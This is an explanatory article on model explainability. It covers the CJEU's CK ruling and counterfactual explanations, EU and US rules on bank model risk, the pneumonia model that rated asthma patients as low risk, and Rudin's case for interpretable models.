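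The firm can still plead secrecy, but it no longer decides whether that defence succeeds. An authority with access to the model can also check whether the explanation matches it, which CK can't do. However, the authority needs the expertise to do this, and the process is slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court found that CK's rights had been infringed.

American courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. Górski contrasts the European approach with *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending. The courts accepted the program's secrecy because the sentencing decision had a separate rationale.

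### Explaining a refusal by what would have changed it

The Court's suggestion about changes in CK's data closely resembles a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. They hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time.

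The same article argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which is part of the law's non-binding preamble. The CJEU has now rejected that reading, but it also suggested a technique very similar to the article's.

Firms have good reasons to like counterfactual explanations. A firm can give one without revealing its model's formula or weights, and can check it exactly by rerunning the model.

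Finding a good counterfactual is an optimisation problem. Let x be the applicant's data, f(x) her score, y′ the score she needed and x′ an altered version of her data. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part grows as the new score gets further from the target, and the second grows as the altered data get further from the real data. The number λ sets the balance between them. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target.

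The software that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights can also search for an explanation by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input data. Starting the search from several random points may produce different explanations, which the firm can offer as a set. The output of a boosted tree model changes in jumps, so the program has no slope to follow and must search another way.

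A lot depends on how the program measures distance. The article proposes

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

where k runs over the inputs. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, found by taking everyone's distance from the median for input k and then taking the median of those distances. Dividing by it makes a change count as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up plain differences, rather than their squares, tends to concentrate the change in one or two inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

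Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would give each student an average predicted grade. Under a measure based on unscaled squares, a student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an 8.4, though American averages normally stop at about 4. Under the scaled measure, the student would have needed a higher exam score but no change in grades.

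With the scaled measure, the counterfactuals for the two black students in the sample raised their exam scores and changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals never mentioned race, even though the same network made their predictions. An applicant therefore can't conclude that a model didn't use her race or sex just because her counterfactual doesn't mention it.

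### One refusal with several true explanations

Suppose a phone company uses this invented score:

score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × late payments + years at current address

The pass mark is 5. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has one late payment on record and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 4 − 3 + 2 = 3, so the company refuses her. Any of these changes would have got her the contract:

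| What would have been different | Her score | Distance without scaling | Distance with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 more income a month | 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 | 2 |
| No late payment | 4 − 0 + 2 = 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Two more years at her address | 4 − 3 + 4 = 5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The last column assumes median absolute deviations of €500 for income, one for late payments and four years for time at an address. With scaling, the company would tell her about her address, which would otherwise come last. Mixed answers, such as €500 more income and one more year at her address, also give a score of 5. All of these statements are true, so the company needs some other basis for choosing which to send.

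The three explanations differ greatly in how useful they are to her. An extra €1,000 would be a 50% pay rise, which few people can arrange. She can only wait to build up time at her address, and she wants the phone now. She can't undo a late payment either, but if she paid on time and the record is wrong, the late-payment explanation is the most useful of the three, because the GDPR entitles her to have the error corrected.

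Even the advice about income can fail, because each counterfactual assumes that nothing else changes. If she moves to another city for a job that pays €1,000 more, her years at her address drop to zero and her score is 6 − 3 + 0 = 3. The company would refuse her again, although its explanation was true. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the inputs as independent. They defend this by arguing that errors in a person's record can be checked one at a time, and that a realistic account of how the inputs affect each other is very hard to build.

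The company may also prefer to give some true explanations over others. A late payment sounds like the applicant's own fault, but if the company cites her address, she might ask what that has to do with paying a phone bill. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this kind of selection. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several varied counterfactuals, and in a case this small the company could send all three.

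But all three together wouldn't show whether the rule was justified. Perhaps people who have lived at an address for ten years are no more likely to pay their bills than people who moved last month. Perhaps one late payment deserves a penalty of one point, in which case she would have scored 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 and passed. The three explanations would still describe the company's rule accurately. Only validation against records of what other customers went on to pay could settle the question, and she doesn't have those records.

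### Three routes to an explanation

EU law now provides for explanations of this kind in three places.

| Route | When a person can use it | What she can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A purely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her | The procedure and principles actually applied, and an explanation of her result | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A check of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, a human's involvement, a chance to give her view, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
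| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation makes a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the original Act, before the 2026 amendments changed the timetable for high-risk systems |

The new Consumer Credit Directive is easier to use than the GDPR. As Górski points out, automated processing only has to be "involved", so a borrower needn't show that the lender drew strongly on a score. The directive also gives her both an explanation and a review of the decision. But it covers consumer credit, so it probably wouldn't have helped CK, since an ordinary phone contract isn't a loan.

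Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring because the directive already covers that. If so, the date Article 86 takes effect makes little difference to borrowers. The article may matter more in recruitment, for example, where a manager uses a ranking to help make the final choice and the GDPR's "solely automated" condition is hard to meet.

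The directive uses much the same language as the GDPR about the "logic" of the processing and its significance. The CJEU's ruling in CK is therefore likely to influence how courts read the directive, although the Court has interpreted only the GDPR so far.

### The charge that the right is a fiction

Górski argues that technical explanations often produce a "regulatory fiction", in which a firm formally complies but the consumer learns nothing she can use. He cites studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of explanation tools, such as passages of text marked as important. *An Uninterpretable Right*, a conference paper on the AI Act, is harsher, calling explanation rights a misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning.

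Górski proposes that firms justify their decisions as well as explain them. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and connect them by argument, not to report her brain activity or stray thoughts during the hearing. If she relies on an expert, she can't just write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should meet the same standard.

Some of his complaint is about formulas and raw weights, and the CJEU has already said that a complex formula alone isn't enough. The rest is harder to answer, because the Court required the firm to explain the procedure, but not to show that it was sound.

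A justification can also mislead if it doesn't give the real reason for a decision. A judge's written reasons matter even if they differ from what the judge was thinking, because a court of appeal can overturn the judgment if they are bad. But if a bank's model refuses someone because of her address and an employee then attributes the refusal to her debts, correcting her debts won't help her. Górski wants a justification in addition to the technical explanation, which is safer than a justification alone, and the CJEU's phrase "actually applied" connects the two.

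The technical criticism is that an explanation can be accurate and still look absurd. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a credit model, a deep decision tree, that rejected an applicant but would have accepted the same person for a loan larger by 38. LIME, an explanation method, likewise gave loan size a positive weight. This is silly as advice, since asking to borrow more should hardly make someone a better risk, but it is useful evidence of odd behaviour in the model. However, people can recognise the behaviour as odd only if they already know that larger loans are normally riskier, because the explanation doesn't include that fact. If the odd behaviour had involved a less familiar input, the applicant would probably have missed it.

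Like a Shapley share, a single counterfactual reveals little about the effect of other changes. The phone company's points score always rewards a higher income, but under a model that doesn't, an applicant might be accepted with €1,000 more and refused with €1,500 more. Günther and colleagues (2025) analyze this limitation mathematically in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* and argue that it has strong implications for auditing and regulation.

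Legal experts are not convinced by the existing tools either. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed technical explanations to legal scholars in a questionnaire and follow-up interviews. They could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The scholars' views of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation helped people exercise their rights, the same test the CJEU derived from the law's purpose.

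The research literature may not be much help to a firm looking for a compliant explanation method. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for such methods from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. But according to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most work meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so.

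### What an applicant could do with a better explanation

A company could send the explanation with a note on how to read it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards that state in ordinary language which conclusions an explanation supports and which it doesn't. These statements rest on mathematical guarantees about the explanation. One of the paper's two worked examples is a counterfactual for a loan decision. A card for the refused phone customer might read: "Our current model would have accepted you if your monthly income had been €1,000 higher and nothing else had changed. Your income was not the only thing that counted against you. This explanation does not show that our model is fair."

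A card like that would prevent some misunderstandings with little effort. The counterfactual about her address might also give her grounds to challenge the rule, which the card would not. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If a lender used the same score for a loan, she could argue that two years at an address is not a financial circumstance. She could argue this only because the explanation had shown that her address counted.

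The lender might answer that people who move frequently are more likely to default. She cannot test this claim, but a data protection authority can, because the GDPR empowers it to obtain all the information it needs for its work, including records of who paid.

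## Bank models: what a lender must understand before using one

Unlike a refused applicant, who needs to understand one decision, a bank has to understand the model behind thousands of them, because a fault can cost it money on every loan the model approves. Banks try to find such faults through model risk management. US supervisors describe good practice in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

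### One credit model, from development to approval

Suppose a bank wants to replace its points-based score for personal loans with a boosted model. The new model uses 60 inputs to estimate each applicant's risk of defaulting within a year.

The developers start by writing down what the model is for, since a model built for personal loans may fail on mortgages. They train it on some past loans and hold back others for testing. Some of the test loans are chosen at random, and others come from a later period so the developers can check whether the patterns last. Opacity hardly matters at this stage, because the developers can measure the model's errors without knowing what causes them.

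The bank then has people who did not build the model validate it. The guidance calls this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge" and says it takes expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. The validators check whether the model is conceptually sound, compare its predictions with outcomes, and plan how the bank will monitor it.

Conceptual soundness means that the model's design makes sense, and opacity interferes most with checking this. With the points score, a validator can ask why a missed payment counts for twice as much as heavy debts. The boosted model has no such lines to question, but she can still examine the data, the assumptions and the list of inputs, which is sometimes enough. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites the student lender Earnest, which paid $2.5 million in 2025 to settle with the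 Massachusetts attorney general. Earnest's model used the default rate at each applicant's college, which counted against graduates of historically Black colleges even if their own credit was strong. A validator could have questioned that input without understanding the rest of the model.

Other faults are hidden in how the model uses a reasonable input. Suppose the boosted model gives a *lower* risk to people who have recently applied for credit many times. In the past, the bank's loan officers approved these applicants only if they saw something reassuring that the data don't record, such as savings at another bank. Those borrowers repaid, so the model learned to associate frequent applications with lower risk. The same officers approved the loans in the test set, so the model passes its tests. But once the bank lets the model decide without the officers, it will lend to frequent applicants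 who have no savings. A validator could catch this by varying the number of applications and plotting the predicted risk, which would fall as applications increased.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what borrowers went on to do. These are invented results for the model's first year:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 50 | 55 |
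| Medium | 3,000 | 120 | 126 |
| High | 2,000 | 180 | 280 |

The model ranks the three groups correctly by risk, so its AUC may be high, but it badly underestimates defaults in the high-risk group. The bank can see this without knowing how the model works, but it can't see the cause, so it doesn't know whether to raise all the high-risk estimates or remove one misleading input. The default figures also arrive a year late and cover only the people the bank approved.

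Monitoring means repeating these comparisons and checking for changes in the applicants or the economy. Validators who know that a model relies heavily on overtime pay can warn the bank before a recession. Without that knowledge, the bank may not discover the problem until borrowers default.

A bank that is satisfied with the model approves it, often with limits on its use, and records it in an inventory with enough information to understand its risks. Validation normally comes before first use, but the guidance allows a bank to use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations and consider tighter controls. If the model is opaque, the manager who approves it can't be confident that the validators have found all the important weaknesses.

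### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced the April 2011 guidance on model risk management, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The passage on conceptual soundness matters most for opaque models. The agencies accept that examining a model's theory may be impractical, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may work better. They don't define interpretability measures, but the term presumably includes post hoc tools such as SHAP, whose results can conflict with one another and depend on the chosen baseline.

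Benchmarking means running another model on the same cases and comparing the results. The bank could score last month's applicants with both the old points score and the boosted model, then examine the biggest disagreements. If the points score penalises frequent applications, these disagreements would probably include the frequent applicants. The comparison wouldn't show which model was right about them, so somebody would still have to think about why frequent applications might lower the risk.

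The new guidance also defines "model" more narrowly than the 2011 text, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A model must now be a "complex quantitative method" or similar approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that apply no such theory. A points score that a manager made up would therefore not count as a model, even if the lender used it to refuse many people.

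The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that nobody at a bank understands its credit model therefore cannot rely on the guidance alone and must link that ignorance to one of these outcomes. The change may be smaller in practice than it looks. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that the 2011 text was also nominally guidance, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule. According to the article, examiners will probably keep asking questions.

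Finally, the new text excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to rely on their own governance for these systems. Better Markets wants the exclusion reversed. It argues that SR 11-7 treated novelty and complexity as reasons for more care, and that the guidance now covers well-understood statistical models while exempting opaque ones.

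That description goes too far, because the guidance still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, including boosted trees and many neural networks, which can be opaque enough to trouble a validator. How much the exclusion matters depends on what banks do with language models. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, the OCC found that banks used generative and agentic AI mainly for productivity and customer experience, but might extend it to "material financial decisions". Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the three agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, so the exclusion may be temporary.

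### Models that a bank buys from a supplier

A bank that buys its credit model faces secrecy as well as complexity, because the supplier may withhold the code, the training data or the method. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, which still applies, sound practice is to learn about the model's design, development data and performance, then check its results over time. The guidance doesn't explain how a bank should learn about a design that the supplier refuses to reveal.

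In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compare how other supervisors have dealt with this problem. The 2011 US guidance suggested that banks might have to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. Japan's supervisor concedes that validators may have to work from the best information they can get. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and says that a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model.

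Taken literally, the UAE rule would exclude much of the AI that banks now use, since the Bank of England's surveys suggest that many firms don't fully understand the AI they buy. Language models would be the hardest to justify because a bank may never find out how the developer trained them. A supervisor would also have to decide how much understanding is enough, which would make the rule less absolute than it sounds.

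One advantage of the strict rule is that it gives banks a reason to demand information before they sign a contract. Under the looser American approach, a bank that badly wants a product can settle for testing its outputs. The EU instead asks developers of general-purpose models to disclose more, through a code of practice that includes a standard documentation form. That would reduce secrecy, but a bank would still find a neural network hard to understand, even with complete documentation.

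### "Super intelligence" and risk judged by consequences

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic kinds that the April guidance leaves out. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, takes its title from a recent executive order. The framework defines the term as the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (OCC, 2026), so it doesn't refer to machines that outthink people.

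Under the framework, a bank may classify a system's risk by the potential consequences, how much authority the bank has given it to act, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

This is a sensible way to decide how much scrutiny a system deserves. A rule that anyone can read may still send money to the wrong account, and nobody needs to know why a language model chose a particular word in a memo. But opacity affects which kinds of scrutiny are possible. The bank's boosted credit model would rank as high-risk because it decides who gets a loan, but its validators would still be unable to follow how it reaches its decisions.

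Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may weigh when classifying a system under the OCC's framework, along with reversibility, data sensitivity and several others. The law firm also reports the OCC's warning that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the rules, though the bank's legal obligations stay the same.

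Better Markets objected to the OCC's framework on 23 November. The group said the framework fails to address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The framework doesn't weaken the lender's duty to give reasons under Regulation B. But most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do, so examiners can enforce little of it.

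Phillip Basil of Better Markets added that the OCC had left out the basic principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. He also called the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, and he has a point. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning a limit on how much AI risk they will accept, yet according to Morrison Foerster's summary, boards and senior managers "may" establish one. The same passage says they "may" name accountable executives, so the framework does mention their role, though only as optional.

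The framework creates no requirements for banks, but Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow such nonbinding guidance closely.

### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues see a problem in how model rules are usually designed, because the models that are hardest to explain face the strictest demands for explanation. Supervisors expect banks to check risky models more thoroughly, and complexity raises a model's risk rating. In the UK guidelines, lack of explainability itself counts towards complexity. An opaque model used for important decisions therefore gets a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements to explain it.

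A ban on opaque models may be what a cautious supervisor wants, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that it could prevent banks from using the best available tools to manage risk. They propose that supervisors sometimes accept a model that falls short of explainability standards, if the shortfall is limited and the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones.

The bank would have to justify this exception. Its developers could compare the complex model with simpler ones in a range of scenarios to show how much accuracy it adds. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may not exist. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute argue, in a report cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones. If the boosted model is barely more accurate than the points score, the bank has no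 reason to give up a model its staff can understand.

The bank would also need safeguards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest frequent tests of whether the outputs stay consistent, closer human oversight, and circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme situations. The bank should be ready to switch the model off quickly in uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers.

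Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. Riskier loans require more of it, and international rules known as the Basel framework let some banks estimate the risk with their own models. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning for this. A low estimate saves the bank money, so supervisors have good reason to distrust a model that nobody can follow. The Basel Committee, which writes the rules, warned in 2001 that a black box gives no confidence in its estimates if bank staff don't understand it well.

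Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement below the standard method's result. Under the final Basel III rules the floor is 72.5%, and it applies to the bank as a whole. Suppose a bank's only assets are $1 billion of personal loans. The standard method counts them as $750 million of risk, the bank's own model counts them as $400 million, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the total:

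| Method | Risk that counts | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | $750 million | $60 million |
| Own model, no floor | $400 million | $32 million |
| Own model, 72.5% floor | $543.75 million | $43.5 million |
| Own model, 90% floor | $675 million | $54 million |

The 90% floor is a stricter, hypothetical example. With it, the bank would save only $6 million, but if the model were badly wrong, the bank would have $22 million more to absorb losses than with no floor. The supervisor gets this protection without having to understand the model.

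An output floor protects depositors from a model that underestimates risk, but it doesn't help a creditworthy applicant whom the model wrongly refuses. Outcomes analysis doesn't help her either, because the bank never sees whether she would have repaid. The bank could estimate how often this happens by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects, though it would have to accept some extra defaults.

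## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the 1990s, a program in Pittsburgh learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, and the case became a well-known warning about opaque models. The error arose because the program learned from patients who had been treated, and their treatment affected whether they survived. A bank can check whether it is turning away good borrowers by lending to a random sample of the people it would have refused, but a hospital can't send home a random sample of seriously ill patients to see who dies.

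### Choosing who can stay at home

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would be cheaper and usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They had 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate and blood test results. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

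The models did about equally well. Of the 30% of patients each model rated lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% died. But one model used nine facts and ten fitted numbers, while the neural network used all 46 facts and about 600 weights.

Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, returned to it two decades later. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks that learned to predict several related outcomes at once. On these patients, their AUC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. On a second, smaller group of patients, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

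Another method produced if-then rules that a doctor could read. One rule in Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, rated patients as low-risk if they were under 23 and had blood oxygen above a certain level. On one of the datasets, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

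The rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a doctor who took the rule as advice would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They could have repaired it, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. Perhaps pregnant women also received intensive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

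The 1997 paper doesn't mention the asthma rule, so the story rests on the later account by Caruana and his colleagues.

### A true pattern that gives dangerous advice

Statisticians call this problem confounding by treatment. A condition looks harmless, or even protective, because people who have it get better care. These invented death rates show how it works:

| | With the usual hospital care | If sent home |
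|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 6% | 25% |
| No asthma | 11% | 15% |

A model trained on hospital patients learns only how often patients die when they receive hospital care, and it correctly predicts that asthma patients die less often. A doctor deciding whom to admit also needs to know how often patients would die without that care, which the data don't show.

Ordinary validation wouldn't catch the mistake. The test patients came from the same hospitals and got the same care, so the asthma rule predicted their deaths well. Correcting the rule would probably have lowered the AUC slightly. A bank has the same problem if its loan officers approved frequent applicants only when they saw something reassuring. In both cases, the model would take over a decision that had shaped its training data.

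Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthma patients. The ideal test would have been to assign patients to hospital or home at random, but the team considered this unethical because some severely ill people would have been assigned to home. They planned instead to study the records of patients whom doctors had treated in both settings.

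### A model made of curves

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model that also includes pairs of inputs, or GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is p, the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The number β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points for one input, and each fᵢⱼ gives extra points for a combination of two inputs, such as age and cancer.

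The program builds the curves by boosting, as in the lender's model with 500 trees. But each tree uses only one input or one pair of inputs, so the trees for age add up to a single graph of risk against age. The program fits the single-input curves first, then looks for pairs that explain the remaining errors. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 graphs.

As with a points score, the calculation that produces the prediction also explains it. A doctor finds the patient's value along the bottom of each graph and reads off the points. Points above zero raise the risk. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other values add nothing, her total is −0.85, and her risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.85), or 30%.

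A doctor looking through the graphs can see that the one for asthma drops below zero for patients who have it. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. Nobody on the original project had noticed either pattern, and both may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The heart rate graph also showed that the data had no recorded values between 40 and 120, because the database stored normal readings as zero.

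A clinician can fix a bad graph by flattening it to zero or redrawing it. The program centres every graph so that its average over the training patients is zero, so removing one doesn't bias the overall level of predicted risk. But flattening the asthma graph only makes the model treat asthma as neither raising nor lowering risk. If asthma patients are in more danger at home, someone has to raise the curve by an amount that can't be worked out from records of hospital patients. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, because the program might learn the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease.

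Caruana and colleagues compared the GA2M with other models on the pneumonia data, and on a larger task of predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC of each:

| Model | Form | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One weight per input | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | One curve per input | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
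| GA2M | Curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | Average of many trees | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M performed best on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. The comparison leaves out the 1990s neural network, but if that network beat logistic regression by 0.02, it would be about level with the GA2M.

The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 graphs. Nobody is likely to check every graph before using the model, although a doctor can look at the few that matter most for one patient. Checking case by case would not have satisfied the pneumonia team, who wanted to find every dangerous pattern in advance.

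### What a readable model leaves open

The GA2M shows that asthma patients die less often, but not why. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causes, since adding or removing a related input can change a curve. The age curve, for example, jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump might come from retirement or a change of insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be noise.

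Doctors caught the asthma pattern because it contradicted what they already knew. They would probably miss a milder case of the same problem. Suppose a heart condition should add 0.8 to the risk score, but the model learns to add only 0.3 because good treatment improved those patients' outcomes. The condition still raises the score, as a doctor would expect, so nobody questions it, and too many heart patients would be sent home. An expert could also make the opposite mistake and remove a surprising pattern that was a real effect of the disease.

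### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The pneumonia team gave up some accuracy to get a model they could read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this trade-off is usually unnecessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she recommends using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

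Her first argument, about faithfulness, is that an explanation either makes the black box unnecessary or is sometimes wrong. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be a readable model that did the same job. One that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the user doesn't know which people.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly while relying on inputs the model doesn't use. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a program with a secret formula that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same results.

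This argument is strong against approximations such as LIME, but it doesn't hold for all explanations. A counterfactual such as "You would have got the contract with €1,000 more income" is correct but incomplete. Rudin's separate objection to counterfactuals is that the most useful one depends on what the applicant would find easiest to change, which the lender rarely knows. For someone looking for hidden faults like the asthma rule, incompleteness is the bigger problem, because the explanation may leave out the fault.

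Rudin's second argument is that accuracy and interpretability don't have to conflict when the data consist of meaningful columns. Many different models can often predict about equally well from a limited set of past cases. If those models are numerous and varied, at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin offers this as a reason to expect readable models to do well in many fields, not as proof that an accurate one always exists.

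Readable models can become more accurate because people notice mistakes in the data and correct them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on fixed data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

### The evidence from lending and medicine

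In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a public challenge in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the FICO data. The result is useful because the organisers had not expected it, but it covers only one dataset and was reported by a member of the winning team.

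Doctors have used points scores, a type of readable model, for decades. Michael Fine, a physician on the pneumonia project, helped develop one for pneumonia using data on more than 50,000 hospital patients. Relias Media's *When should you admit?* reported an estimate that the score could reduce admissions by 31%. Fine warned that doctors should combine it with their own judgement, since it left out some things that affect their decisions. Rudin argues that readable models make this easier, because a doctor can see what the score already includes and adjust for the rest.

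Computers can now design such scores. Rudin describes a program that tries whole-number points from −10 to 10 for each fact and looks for the combination with the lowest total of prediction error and a penalty for each fact used. The search is hard, and one of her collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by hand.

Most of the famous gap in the pneumonia project, 0.86 for the network against 0.77 for logistic regression, seems to reflect one poor regression, so it is weaker evidence against Rudin than it looks. The figures come from the second group of patients, whom Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) studied in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. Their logistic regression scored 0.829 when they trained it on 800 patients but only 0.774 with 1,601. More data shouldn't normally make a model worse, and the team suspected the way it had selected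 inputs. The learned rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network's 0.863.

Other medical comparisons have had mixed results. Wu, Rosenfeld and Clermont (2014), in *Using Data-Driven Rules to Predict Mortality in Severe Community Acquired Pneumonia*, found that readable rules predicted deaths better than a set of leading machine learning models. *Machine learning methods to predict 30-day hospital readmission outcome among US adults* found that rules predicted readmission after pneumonia better than most other methods, but not better than XGBoost, a popular boosting program. Podda, Bacciu and colleagues (2018), in *A machine learning approach to estimating preterm infants survival*, found that a neural network predicted the survival of very premature babies slightly better than logistic regression.

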